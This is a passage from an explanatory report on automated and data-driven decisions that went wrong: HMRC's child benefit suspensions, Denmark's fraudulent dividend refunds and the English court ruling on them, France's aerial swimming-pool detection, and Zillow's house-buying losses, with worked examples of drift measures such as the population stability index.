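| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
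| July 2026 (to 27 July) | 23,700 | 39% |

HMRC could close an eligible case as soon as it found a payslip or took a phone call. It could end someone's benefit only after the claimant replied or the deadline passed, and it had extended the deadline by four weeks. The low rate in November is therefore weak evidence of how many claimants had moved abroad.

The "over 8000" comes from the National Audit Office's summary of its report. It almost certainly refers to the 8,829 people HMRC confirmed as eligible by means other than the payroll check. But HMRC had also stopped payments to the other 5,327, so 14,156 is the better figure for April.

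Even the final figures are uncertain. Some of the people counted as ineligible may be eligible parents who never replied, and HMRC has not published how many there were. Some of those who confirmed their eligibility by telephone may have been living abroad. Formal requests for HMRC to reconsider also helped reduce the number found ineligible from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July.

### Stopping payment before asking

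HMRC has a reasonable case for using the data. It found thousands of people who were receiving money they were not entitled to, and the National Audit Office thinks that HMRC should continue with such methods. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The estimate is unaudited and works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That is more than two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children, so the estimate must cover payments over several years.

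HMRC could have made nearly all of these savings while waiting for claimants to reply before stopping their payments. At 2026–27 rates, a month of child benefit is about £117 for one child and £195 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, or 2% to 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of that. Eligible families who replied in time would have kept their payments.

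HMRC said it suspended payments immediately because it had done so in similar small-scale exercises and because the high rate of ineligible claims in the pilot seemed to justify it. But this exercise was not small, with more than 20,000 enquiries, and even in the pilot 39% of the people who lost their payments were eligible. HMRC had expected only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, but some told reporters of financial trouble and of distress at having to hand over bank and medical records. The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees HMRC, criticised its approach as cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

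HMRC later paid eligible families what it owed them. By April 2026 it had also paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it regards this low figure as a sign that few had serious cause for complaint. The figure is weak evidence of that, because people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their money.

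HMRC also said that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each suspension by hand. This is narrowly true, but apart from checks for things like a death or an existing enquiry, the staff had little evidence beyond the match itself. A human decision adds a safeguard only if the person has other evidence to consider, and the payroll records would have provided some.

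### The Australian scale of data quality

The Australian Taxation Office has a useful way to judge how far to trust a source. Its second commissioner, Hirschhorn (2025), described six levels of data in *Speech to UNSW 16th ATAX International Conference*, four months before HMRC's rollout began.

| Level | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the taxpayer has it, such as receipts for work expenses | The office relies on what the taxpayer provides |
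| 2 | The office can obtain it afterwards, perhaps not in bulk | Checking individual claims |
| 3 | Available in bulk, but not good enough to show to taxpayers | An indicator of risk |
| 4 | High quality | Helping taxpayers as they fill in a return |
| 5 | Very high quality | Filling in the return in advance, as presumptively correct |
| 6 | So reliable that the tax system is designed around it | The basis of the system itself |

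The travel data belongs at level 3 under the Home Office's advice, where it can justify asking questions but not drawing conclusions. HMRC stopped payments straight away, treating the data more like level 5, as correct until the claimant proved otherwise.

The scale has no rule for which actions each level permits. But Hirschhorn also argued that an authority must understand what a mistake would do to the taxpayer before it acts on data. Together, the scale and this argument suggest that the more harm an action would do if the data were wrong, the better the data must be. Level 3 is good enough for sending a letter, which takes up some of an eligible parent's time. Stopping her payments needs more evidence, such as a payroll check that finds no UK job and a letter that goes unanswered. Denmark's tax authority faced the same question about making payments rather than stopping them, when it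 paid refunds on false claims.

The scale rates a source as a whole, but the quality of the travel data depended on who was travelling. Only 10% of the Northern Ireland claimants were ineligible, against 39% overall, so for them a missing return flight was very poor evidence of emigration. It would be better to rate each use of a source separately, and to repeat the rating whenever something like the time window changes.

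Hirschhorn also warned against "data hubris", or too much faith in one's data. Since most people are honest, he said, an authority should treat a high hit rate as a probable sign of hubris until it has shown otherwise. HMRC instead took the pilot's 61% as confirmation that it could suspend payments immediately. This was the rate after its staff had looked at the evidence, not a raw count of matches. But it included people who had not replied, and HMRC would have done well to find out how many of them had really left.

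He also argued that a tax authority remains responsible for its data after legally sharing it. He called this a lesson of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income data to wrongly demand money from welfare recipients. The Home Office had no such role in the British case. Its agreement did not require HMRC to report changes in how it used the data, so the Home Office, which best understood the gaps in the travel records, had no say when HMRC dropped the check that made up for some of them.

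### Repairs since March 2026

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a different procedure. It now checks payroll records first and gives the claimant a month to reply before suspending payments. If the claimant does not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before making a decision. Everyone first gets a shorter form, and only people who may qualify under the Withdrawal Agreement get the longer one. HMRC asks for two pieces of evidence instead of four, and claimants who did not travel as planned can say so on the form.

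The matching has improved too. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, which should remove from the matches many people who flew out and came back another way. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. At first it opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case.

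It is too early to say how much better the results are. Marks reported that almost half of the cases closed by 27 July 2026 were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes people cleared by the payroll check, whom the new enquiries exclude. Without those 5,327 people, the first rollout's rate would be about 51%, so the comparison shows no clear improvement in targeting. The new rate may still rise, because HMRC had closed only about 650 of almost 4,100 enquiries, and last time the eligible cases closed first. A mistake now clearly does much less harm, because a parent who replies in time keeps her payments.

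The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, opened an inquiry into the case and took written evidence until 3 July 2026. The committee's chair said HMRC deserved credit for piloting the idea, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. In November the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) again put fraud and error in child benefit at £270 million, high enough for the auditor to qualify his opinion on HMRC's accounts. HMRC does not expect its residence checks to reduce the figure until the accounts for 2027–28.

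HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast over five years. To make up some of the shortfall, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to look further back for absences, this time deliberately. It says it will not open an enquiry if the absence came before the child benefit award, and it will take steps to avoid investigating the same person twice. Those safeguards would help parents whose children were born after the absence, but not someone like Vincent, who was already claiming when she cancelled her holiday. She would have to rely on the payroll check or on answering the letter in time.

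## Denmark's dividend tax refunds: false claims in the correct form

Denmark's tax authority, then known as SKAT, made payments on even weaker evidence than HMRC had used to stop them. Between August 2012 and July 2015, it paid 4,170 claims for dividend tax refunds, worth almost DKK 12.1 billion (about £1.4 billion), although none of the claimants was entitled to a refund. SKAT processed the claims without machine learning, checking that the papers were complete but not whether the claimant had owned shares or borne any tax.

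SKAT later sued traders, agents and others in London. The High Court's judgment in *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) followed 108 days of hearings and describes in detail how the refund office worked.

### How a dividend tax refund works

In those years a Danish listed company withheld 27% of any dividend and paid it to SKAT as tax on its shareholders. It sent the other 73% to the central securities depository, which passed it to investors through banks and custodians (firms that hold shares for clients). Under Denmark's tax treaties, some foreign investors owed a lower rate or no tax. US pension funds, for example, generally owed nothing. Since the company withheld 27% regardless, these investors had to claim the difference back from SKAT.

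Suppose a company declares a dividend of DKK 100 million and pays DKK 27 million of it to SKAT as withheld tax. A US pension fund with a tenth of the shares receives DKK 7.3 million and can reclaim DKK 2.7 million. A second fund, which held no shares, submits the same kind of documents and claims the same amount. If SKAT pays both, the second refund comes out of tax that other shareholders owed. SKAT has still collected far more tax on this dividend than it has refunded, so the totals don't reveal the false claim.

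The actual claims followed "cum-ex" trades, in which the parties agree the sale on or before the day the company declares a dividend, but the seller does not have to deliver the shares until after the company has recorded its shareholders. The buyers behind these claims never received any shares. Their custodians credited them with a sum calculated from the dividend, and agents then claimed refunds on the buyers' behalf for tax that nobody had withheld from that sum.

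These are SKAT's internal audit figures for all claims submitted on its standard form, valid or not. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Claims | Paid (DKK million) | Average per claim (DKK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6,019 | 223 | 37,000 |
| 2011 | 7,129 | 310 | 43,000 |
| 2012 | 10,302 | 408 | 40,000 |
| 2013 | 12,765 | 1,476 | 116,000 |
| 2014 | 16,374 | 4,131 | 252,000 |
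| 2015 | 11,644 (to August) | 6,350 (to June) | – |

The averages are approximate because the audit may have dated claims and payments differently. But the 4,170 claims in the lawsuit averaged DKK 2.9 million, about 67 times the average for 2011, the year before those claims began. The court counted each custodian's advice as one claim, and a form could cover several, so the amount on a form was sometimes larger than a single claim.

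### What the clerk checked

Four agents submitted the claims to SKAT. Each claim consisted of a covering letter, the form, a power of attorney, one or more "credit advices" (notices in which a custodian told its client of a payment), and a certificate of the client's tax status from its home country.

One clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90% of the claims made on the form. He had learned the job informally from his manager in the mid-1980s and had almost no supervision. If the papers were in order, he entered the claim in a data system called 3S, and SKAT paid it. By 2015 he was handling 70 to 80 claims a day, which leaves about six minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

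| Question | What SKAT did |
|---|---|
| Is this the right form, and is it complete? | Checked, though it still accepted an outdated version |
| Is there a credit advice, and do the figures agree? | Checked |
| Does the client have a favourable tax status in a treaty country? | Checked for the certificate |
| May the agent act for the client? | Checked for the power of attorney |
| Did the client own the shares when the company declared the dividend? | Did not ask |
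| Did the company withhold tax from the payment to this client? | Did not ask |
| Do all the claims on one dividend add up to a believable share of the tax? | No sign that anyone looked |

The first four are close to format checks. Comparing the figures is a logical check, but it only shows that the claimant's own papers agree. A check of substance would have addressed the next two questions, for example by consulting a record of shareholdings from a source the claimant did not control.

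Some of the documents were genuine, which made the whole set look more reliable than it was. A certificate from the US tax authority, for example, is good evidence that a pension fund is exempt from US tax, but no evidence that the fund owned shares in Carlsberg.

SKAT checked only whether the papers were complete. It did not check whether they were true or, more basically, whether they would prove the claim if they were true. The form used the term "beneficial owner" without explaining it, and did not require anyone to certify that the client was entitled to a refund. Most of the credit advices recorded only that the custodian had credited a sum relating to a dividend, and custodians also issue such advices to people who are not shareholders. So in most cases, a clerk who confirmed every statement in the papers still would not have known whether to pay the refund.

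The advices from one custodian, North Channel Bank, went further and stated the client's "holdings" on the day of the dividend, although the client had none. The bank used standard software for recording trades, and the judge could not tell whether the software had ignored data showing that there were no shares or had treated every trade as ending in delivery. In either case, the software produced a false record from trades that, as far as the evidence showed, the bank had entered correctly. The false record made no difference to the outcome, because Nielsen said he would not have read that advice as information about ownership.

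### A clerk following a fixed rule

According to the judgment, a person at SKAT opened and approved each bundle of claims, and SKAT used software to record the approved claims and arrange payment. Some summaries nevertheless describe the refunds as a computer failure, which the judgment does not support. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a law firm commentary, describes SKAT's system as "largely automated" and says it made payments because someone had programmed it to. The judge does use the words "fully automated", but about one of the trading schemes in 2015. New Law Journal is closer to the judgment in calling SKAT's approach clerical.

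The case is still relevant to automated decisions because Nielsen applied a fixed rule, although he did so by hand. His job did not include judging whether a claim was valid, so a program with the same instructions would have paid the same claims faster. Like the HMRC staff who suspended payments by hand, he therefore provided little protection against wrong decisions.

### Why SKAT lost in the English court

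The judge, Andrew Baker, found that all 4,170 refund claims were invalid under Danish law. Sanjay Shah, whose Solo group was behind most of them, said he had thought they were valid, but Baker did not believe him. Baker still dismissed every disputed legal claim that SKAT brought to trial.

SKAT had sued for deceit, the English law of fraud by misrepresentation. To win, it had to prove that someone made a false statement to it, knowing the statement was false or not caring whether it was true, and that SKAT relied on that statement when it paid. SKAT also demanded its money back on other grounds, but based them on the same alleged statements.

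A computer can rely on a statement for this purpose. In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), an earlier English case, the defendants had caused car orders to be entered into a computer with a discount they knew the buyers were not entitled to. Baker agreed with the principle and gave the example of an online form that rejects any application with a certain box unticked. The form's designer required the tick because it makes a statement that matters. If an applicant ticks the box falsely and the computer accepts the application, the system's owner has relied on the statement, even though no human has read it. Baker called this "systemic reliance" and held that it can also apply to a clerk who checks the boxes without thinking about them.

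The law therefore allowed SKAT to win without showing that Nielsen held any particular belief. To do so, it had to show that its process required the form and the credit advice *because* they would state that the client owned the shares and had borne the tax. SKAT offered no evidence from anyone who had designed the process.

One of SKAT's answers was that a tax authority obviously wants to pay only valid claims, so anyone who applies for a refund must be telling it that the conditions are met. Baker rejected this partly for lack of evidence, since tax authorities sometimes choose to pay when the strict conditions may not be met, as Belgium's was known to do. He also pointed out that the argument, if right, would show an implied statement that the client was entitled to a refund, whereas SKAT had alleged four much more specific statements about ownership, dividends and tax under Danish law.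 He concluded that the form and the credit advices made none of those four statements.

The covering letters were a partial exception, because three of the four agents had used wording that might have meant that the company had withheld tax from the client's payment, which would have been false. But Nielsen ignored covering letters. Baker found that Nielsen would have processed the claims the same way even if the agents had openly written in the letters that the payments were compensation and not dividends.

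SKAT also said that it had trusted applicants to do the right thing, and that Nielsen would have refused a claim if someone had told him there were no shares. Baker replied that a general belief in people's honesty is not reliance on a particular statement. He considered the argument about Nielsen to rest on the wrong comparison, because the legal test is what SKAT would have done if nobody had made the statement, not what it would have done if somebody had told it the whole truth.

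English courts normally presume that a fraudulent statement had its intended effect, and the presumption is hard to rebut. It failed here because of evidence in SKAT's own files. In 2006 a French company, BT Opera, claimed a refund of DKK 405 million on a single dividend from the telecoms company TDC, more than half of all the tax on that dividend. According to TDC's website, another shareholder owned 88% of the company. SKAT's officials discussed share lending and trading around the dividend date, and recognised that the usual documents could not show whether such a claimant was entitled to a refund. SKAT later simplified the form, dropping a requirement for the Danish company to certify that it had deducted tax. An official wrote "I dare not quantify our losses" about unjustified refunds in February 2012, months before the first of the disputed claims.

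Baker concluded that SKAT knew it was not receiving the statements it later sued over, but paid anyway. He described its controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". SKAT lost because it could not point to a false statement that had made it pay. Its carelessness was not the reason, since a fraudster cannot defend himself by saying that the victim should have noticed. An institution that asks fewer questions therefore has fewer false answers it can sue over.

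SKAT obtained permission to appeal the ruling in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal will hear the case in March 2027, according to Dechert. Courts elsewhere, with different laws and evidence, have reached outcomes more favourable to SKAT. A Danish court convicted Shah and several others, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against several parties. By the time of the English judgment, SKAT had recovered about DKK 3.6 billion in cash from various sources, or 30% of what it had paid on these claims.

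### What the ruling could mean for AI systems

The ruling covers a clerk handling paper forms and, as a matter of principle, computers that follow a rule. Commentators have inferred that it also applies to AI. In *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority*, a note for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Clarke expects the ruling to influence deceit cases in which AI systems carry out financial or administrative decisions. Dechert argues that a business will struggle to prove fraud if it cannot explain its system's design or show that the system depended on certain information being true.

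That seems a fair reading, but Dechert also says that the "inadequacy" of an automated or AI system will defeat such a claim. This goes too far, because a bank with poor checks can still win if it asked the applicant for her income, she lied, and her answer affected the decision.

Proving this is fairly easy for a fixed rule, such as one that refuses any application without a stated income. It could be harder for a trained model with several hundred inputs, because nobody decided in advance how much each should count. The bank could rerun the model without the false value, or with the true one, and see whether it would still have approved the loan. It is unclear how much weight an English court would give this test. A written record of why the bank asks for each item would also help. SKAT had no such record to show the court, but writing one takes very little work when the system is being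 built.

The ruling also matters less for an institution that has other remedies. A lender can usually sue for an unpaid debt without proving that the borrower lied. But a tax authority that has paid a refund to a foreign company with no assets left may only be able to pursue the people who organised the claim, and it may well need to prove fraud against them.

### Asking for the missing fact

The cheapest remedy, recommended in a draft SKAT report in September 2015, would have been to add a line to the form in which claimants declared that they were shareholders when the company distributed the dividend. A dishonest claimant could still have signed it, but SKAT would then have had a false statement to sue over, and the requirement might have prevented some of the claims. Baker was not persuaded that the organisers would have gone ahead if they had thought that doing so involved telling SKAT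 something false. His finding concerns these particular people, some of whom he found dishonest in other ways, so it would be unwise to count on the same scruple in others.

### Matching claims to the tax received

SKAT received the withheld tax from each company, so it could have compared the tax on each dividend with the refunds claimed on it. The claims in the lawsuit alone came to 48.7% of the tax on Carlsberg's dividend for 2014 and 75% for 2015. The shares were similarly high for Danske Bank and TDC in both years. A running total of claims for each company would have made these high shares obvious. An official had used the same comparison to question the BT Opera claim in 2006.

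The comparison detects fraud only when it is large. In the invented example, the false claim is 10% of the tax on the dividend, and any sensible threshold would let it through, since foreign investors may well own that much of the company. The comparison would probably have missed the first Danish claims too. But about DKK 11 billion of the DKK 12.1 billion came from trading in 2014 and 2015, so even a check that first raised an alarm in early 2014 could have prevented most of the loss.

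Matching each claim to the tax on particular shares is much harder. The company's old certificate would not have been enough, because a company pays its dividend into a chain of custodians and often does not know who is at the end of it. SKAT paid 84 of the disputed claims on the old form, and the examples in evidence lacked the certificate. Tax authorities would need custodians to report who held what on the relevant date. SKAT took part in OECD talks on such a scheme, called TRACE, but the talks produced nothing in time. Tax authorities would also need to check custodians' reports against the central depository or another independent source. Four of the custodians that issued the Danish credit advices belonged to Shah's group, so their reports would not have been independent. For sales taxes, some countries get their own record by clearing each electronic invoice before the buyer receives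 it.

### Holding back unusual refunds

Danish law gave SKAT six months to pay a refund, so it had time to examine large claims before paying them. The disputed claims arrived at an average of about 27 a week, which a small team could have examined, though they would have bunched around the dividend season. Honest investors would have waited longer for their money, which is a real cost when the claim is large. Holding only claims far above the usual size would have spared nearly all the small ones this delay.

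Delaying a payment helps only if staff use the time to get better evidence. SKAT held the BT Opera claim for about ten months while it asked for more documents, at a time when the normal limit was 30 days. Most of what it is known to have received came from the claimant or its bank, including a declaration that BT Opera was the beneficial owner. SKAT paid in August 2007, and the surviving files do not show what persuaded it. The case is therefore good evidence that staff could spot an odd claim, but it gives little reason to think that waiting alone would have stopped a bad one.

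### Limits on volume per claimant

A cap on refunds per claimant would be simple to program, but it could block valid large claims from pension funds, and organisers could avoid it by spreading their claims over more entities. Some of the Solo trades in 2014 and 2015 already involved several buyers at once. Counting by agent and by custodian would have been better. All 4,170 claims came through four agents and rested on advices from eight custodians, one of which, Solo Capital Partners, supported claims of DKK 5.4 billion. A sudden rise in claims backed by one small firm is a good reason to ask questions, though not to refuse payment automatically.

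Australia shows why such limits have to suit the type of fraud. In 2022 the Australian Taxation Office began Operation Protego in response to a wave of claims for refunds of goods and services tax (GST), the country's sales tax, by people whose businesses did not exist. The office estimates that it paid about A$2 billion to some 57,000 people, or about A$35,000 each, whereas the average Danish claim was worth about £340,000. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging ordinary businesses would have missed many of the Australian claims, and there was no small group of custodians to watch. A more useful trigger would be a refund claim from a newly registered business that has shown no sign of trading.

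## French aerial images and Zillow house prices: data unlike the training data

The French tax authority uses a trained model to find undeclared swimming pools on aerial photographs, and the US property company Zillow used models to price the houses it bought, whereas the British and Danish tax authorities used no trained model for the decisions that went wrong. Both the French and Zillow models received inputs that their training data covered badly. In France an official looks at every detection before the owner hears of it, but Zillow paid for thousands of houses before it could find out whether its forecasts were right.

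### From a photograph to a tax letter

French owners pay property tax on a notional rental value, which a permanent pool raises. The tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), began testing a detection system named Foncier innovant in nine départements in autumn 2021 and extended it to the whole mainland a year later. An April 2024 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, and a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, describe the steps:

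1. The national mapping institute photographs the entire country from the air every three years. Each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground.
2. A neural network assigns every pixel to a class, such as building or water, according to its colour. The software then turns the grid of pixels into outlines of buildings and pools.
3. A second program compares the outlines with the land register, building permits and owners' declarations, and lists the mismatches.
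4. An official checks each mismatch on screen. If it looks genuine, the DGFiP asks the owner to declare the pool, and the tax follows.

Only the second step uses machine learning. The third is data matching, and it makes mistakes of its own.

| Error | Where it arises | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A farm tarpaulin or solar panel passes for a pool | Image model | An official who looks at the photograph |
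| A blue roof in an overseas département passes for a pool | Image model | Training on local images |
| A pool goes to the neighbour, whose house is closer to it | Matching | Property boundaries, or the neighbour's reply |
| The pool is real but not taxable | The photograph lacks the relevant fact | The owner's reply |

The blue roofs are the clearest example of an out-of-distribution input. The DGFiP told the Assemblée nationale that the algorithm had to learn not to identify them as pools. It delayed the overseas rollout until late 2024, partly for this reason and partly because it was waiting for recent photographs. Until then, overseas owners escaped a check that mainland owners faced, and the national audit court objected to the unequal treatment. But an immediate rollout would have meant relying on a model that the DGFiP already knew confused roofs with water in those places.

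More training would not solve the last problem in the table. A pool is taxable if moving it would mean demolishing it, and a photograph from above often cannot show that. The official may have to exchange letters with the owner to find out.

### Why most detections are false

The DGFiP told the Assemblée nationale that more than 60% of the automatic detections are false positives. It deliberately chose a setting that produces more false detections but misses fewer untaxed pools, because it considered missed pools unfair to owners who pay.

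An invented district with 1,000 undeclared pools shows the trade-off:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared pools found | 700 | 900 |
| False detections | 175 | 1,350 |
| Share of detections that are false | 20% | 60% |
| Checks by officials | 875 | 2,250 |

The loose setting finds 200 more pools but requires 1,375 more checks, or about seven per extra pool. At five minutes a check, each extra pool takes an official a little over half an hour. In the nine-département trial, a newly taxed pool brought in an average of about €200 a year, plus €280 in back taxes. On these assumptions, the extra tax easily covers the cost of the checks, as long as officials reliably reject the false detections.

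Two other published error rates look much lower:

| Figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% false | DGFiP, to parliament | Automatic detections, before an official looks |
| 30% to 40% wrong | Solidaires Finances Publiques, a trade union | Pools in the test phase; the exact base is unclear |
| Under 6% not confirmed | DGFiP, in its review of the trial | Owners' replies, after the official's check |

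ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, a trade press report, gives the union's figure, and the DGFiP's *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, from August 2022, gives the last one. The first and last figures are compatible. Of 100 detections, officials might reject 60 and write to 40 owners, of whom about 38 would confirm that they had a taxable pool. The 94% confirmation rate is good evidence that the officials' check works, but very little evidence about how well the model works. None of these rates includes the undeclared pools that the model misses.

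### Results to 2026

The trial added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls, increasing the number taxed in those départements by 5.7%. The increase ranged from 2.6% in the Alpes-Maritimes to 12.8% in the Ardèche. Owners in the Ardèche may have been less inclined to declare their pools, or the model may work better on the landscape there. To find out which, the DGFiP would have to check a random sample of photographs from both départements by hand and count the pools the model had missed.

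By June 2023, after the mainland rollout, the DGFiP had contacted more than 120,000 owners. The Connexion's *French tax officials to hunt out undeclared sheds and verandas* reports 140,000 detected pools, and the Sénat reports about 150,000 potentially taxable ones. These figures probably come from different stages of the procedure.

The revenue figures also need careful reading. 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l'IA du fisc élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026) reports that the authority has recovered €40 million from undeclared pools. The DGFiP forecast the same sum in 2022, so the press may be repeating the forecast. The project's total budget is €35.2 million, of which the DGFiP had spent €31.1 million by the end of 2024. The Sénat judged that the project had already paid for itself. However, a July 2026 report by the Assemblée nationale cites the audit court's finding that the DGFiP had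 expected gains of €130 million by 2022 and had achieved €11.1 million. Much of that shortfall must come from timing, since the system covered only nine départements for most of 2022.

The authority is now looking for other undeclared buildings. It started with a third of the départements in 2024, and the last third was due in 2026. In November 2026, Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* reported that owners of garden sheds and verandas could soon receive letters. Sheds of 10 to 15 square metres are the most exposed, according to 24matins.

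This changes what the model has to recognise, so the error rates for pools are a poor guide. At 25 centimetres per pixel, a shed of 10 square metres covers about 160 pixels, while a pool of 8 by 4 metres covers 512. Sheds also come in many colours and often stand under trees. It would be sensible to measure false detections again for each type of building and each region before deciding how many officials the checks will need.

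### How price forecasts became Zillow's offers

Zillow runs a large US property website, best known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a house is worth. In 2018 it began buying houses through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, carried out light repairs and tried to resell the houses within a few months. From February 2021, the Zestimate was the opening offer for eligible houses in some cities. Zillow assessed each house more closely before making a final offer.

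The Zestimate describes the present, but a company that resells houses needs a price several months ahead. In this invented example, the model has learned from a market in which prices rise by 1.5% a month:

| | Forecast: prices rise 1.5% a month | Outcome: prices rise 0.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Resale price after five months | $431,000 | $410,000 |
| Repairs, fees and interest | $30,000 | $30,000 |
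| Purchase price at which Zillow breaks even | $401,000 | $380,000 |

If Zillow pays $401,000, it loses $21,000, although the house has gained value and the estimate of today's price was perfect.

Errors in estimating today's price also cost money, even when they cancel out on average. Suppose 100 houses are worth $400,000 each, and the model values half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Owners accept 30 of the high offers and only 10 of the low ones, so Zillow overpays by an average of $10,000 on the 40 houses it buys. A test on all 100 houses would have shown no bias. In mid-2021, Zillow's published median error for houses that were not on the market was 6.9%. It aimed to come within about 2% of break-even on each resale. Inspections would have reduced the error before the final offer, but the 2% target left little room for the error that remained.

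### The market and the write-down

US house prices were almost 20% higher in the summer of 2021 than a year earlier, the fastest annual rise in the history of the S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller national index until a slightly faster one in the spring of 2022. Growth slowed in the autumn of 2021, but national prices did not fall that year. The usual summary, that a model trained on rising prices was then used on falling ones, is therefore not quite right for the country as a whole. Slower growth was enough to cause losses for a business with thin margins.

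Zillow was also buying houses much faster. It reported buying 3,805 in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. It ended September with 9,790 houses in stock and contracts to buy another 8,172. In October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog in repairs and closings.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its stock of houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 per house, because it had paid more for houses in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it still had to buy. The segment that included the programme lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow's annual results.

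### Model, data or management

Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed forecasting, writing that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He also rejected treating 2021 as a freak year and adjusting the models, because something equally unexpected could happen again.

The Wall Street Journal gave a different account later that month. It reported that managers, anxious to catch up with their rival Opendoor, had raised offers to win more houses and limited pricing staff's freedom to overrule the algorithm. Shareholders who sued Zillow also alleged that managers had added to the models' prices. If that is right, part of the loss came from these increases.

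The input data may also have contributed to Zillow's loss. Public sale records show prices that buyers and sellers agreed on weeks or months earlier, so a model trained on them reflects a slowdown late. This is a general weakness of house price data, and its share of the loss is unknown.

Opendoor bought even more houses than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021, in the same market, and took no comparable write-down that autumn, which suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's losses. But a year later, when rising mortgage rates had cooled the market much more sharply, Opendoor wrote down its inventory of houses by $573 million in a single quarter. Most likely, Zillow's decisions explain why it lost so much so early, but all companies in the business faced the underlying risk.

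Zillow's managers also decided how much money to risk on untested forecasts. Zillow could check a price forecast only when it resold the house, and at the end of September it had almost 18,000 houses in stock or under contract whose resale price it did not yet know. Managers could have limited that number and raised the limit only as earlier resales met their forecasts. This would have reduced the loss whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the offers, but it would also have slowed Zillow's growth, which its managers wanted to avoid.

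### Measuring a shift with the population stability index

The most common measure of distribution shift in credit scoring is the **population stability index** (PSI). The analyst divides a variable, such as income, into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin at two times. If *p* is the reference share and *q* the current share, the index is the sum over bins of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*). It is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart.

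Suppose a lender built its model with four income bins, each set to hold 25% of applicants. The bins now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

| Bin | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest incomes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest incomes | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.470 | 0.071 |
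| PSI | | | | | 0.228 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a major one. Some lenders set the upper threshold at 0.2, which would make this result major instead of moderate. The thresholds are not derived from any theory about when a model stops working.

The PSI thresholds also don't account for the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (*B* − 1)/*n*, where *B* is the number of bins and *n* the number of current cases, assuming a very large reference group. With ten bins, that is 0.09 for 100 applicants, almost enough to reach the first threshold, and 0.0009 for 10,000. Thresholds that suit a large lender would therefore give false alarms to a small one that checks weekly.

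An empty bin is also a problem, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Analysts usually substitute a small share such as 0.01%. But the empty bin may be the most informative one. HMRC's unnoticed switch to a longer data window, for example, would have put cases into departure years that had been empty in the pilot.

The index would probably not have warned Zillow if it had covered only the features of the houses, because floor areas, ages and numbers of bedrooms can stay the same when a market cools. The cooling changes how those features relate to the resale price, which is called concept drift. To detect it, a company has to compare forecasts with outcomes, which arrive late. Quicker but weaker signs include the share of listings with price cuts and how long houses take to get an offer.

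### Measuring how unusual a single case is

The PSI describes a group of records, so it cannot identify a single unusual record in an otherwise normal week. Distance-based detection finds such records by measuring how far each new case lies from the training data. The simplest approach sets a minimum and maximum for each variable, but it misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

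The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between variables. If two variables have correlation *r*, and a case lies *a* and *b* standard deviations from their respective averages, the squared distance is (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²)/(1 − *r*²).

Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.8. A large house with many rooms might be 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.5. A converted barn with the same floor area but a number of rooms 1.5 standard deviations below average has a squared distance of 22.5. If the data follow a normal distribution, only 1% of houses have a squared distance above 9.2, so the barn is very unusual even though neither value is unusual on its own. A model trained mainly on ordinary houses has little basis for pricing the barn.

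Real records rarely follow a normal distribution, and many fields are categories such as occupation. An alternative is to measure the distance to the most similar cases in the training data, but someone must then decide how to compare a change of job with $5,000 of debt. With hundreds of variables, differences in fields that barely matter can outweigh a difference in the one that does. A case can also resemble the training data and still be false, especially if someone has altered it to look ordinary.

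### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

Sending only borderline scores to a person would have missed the lost digit in the card limit. This practice can also fail badly for unfamiliar cases, because the model computes their probabilities with a formula it learned from different data.

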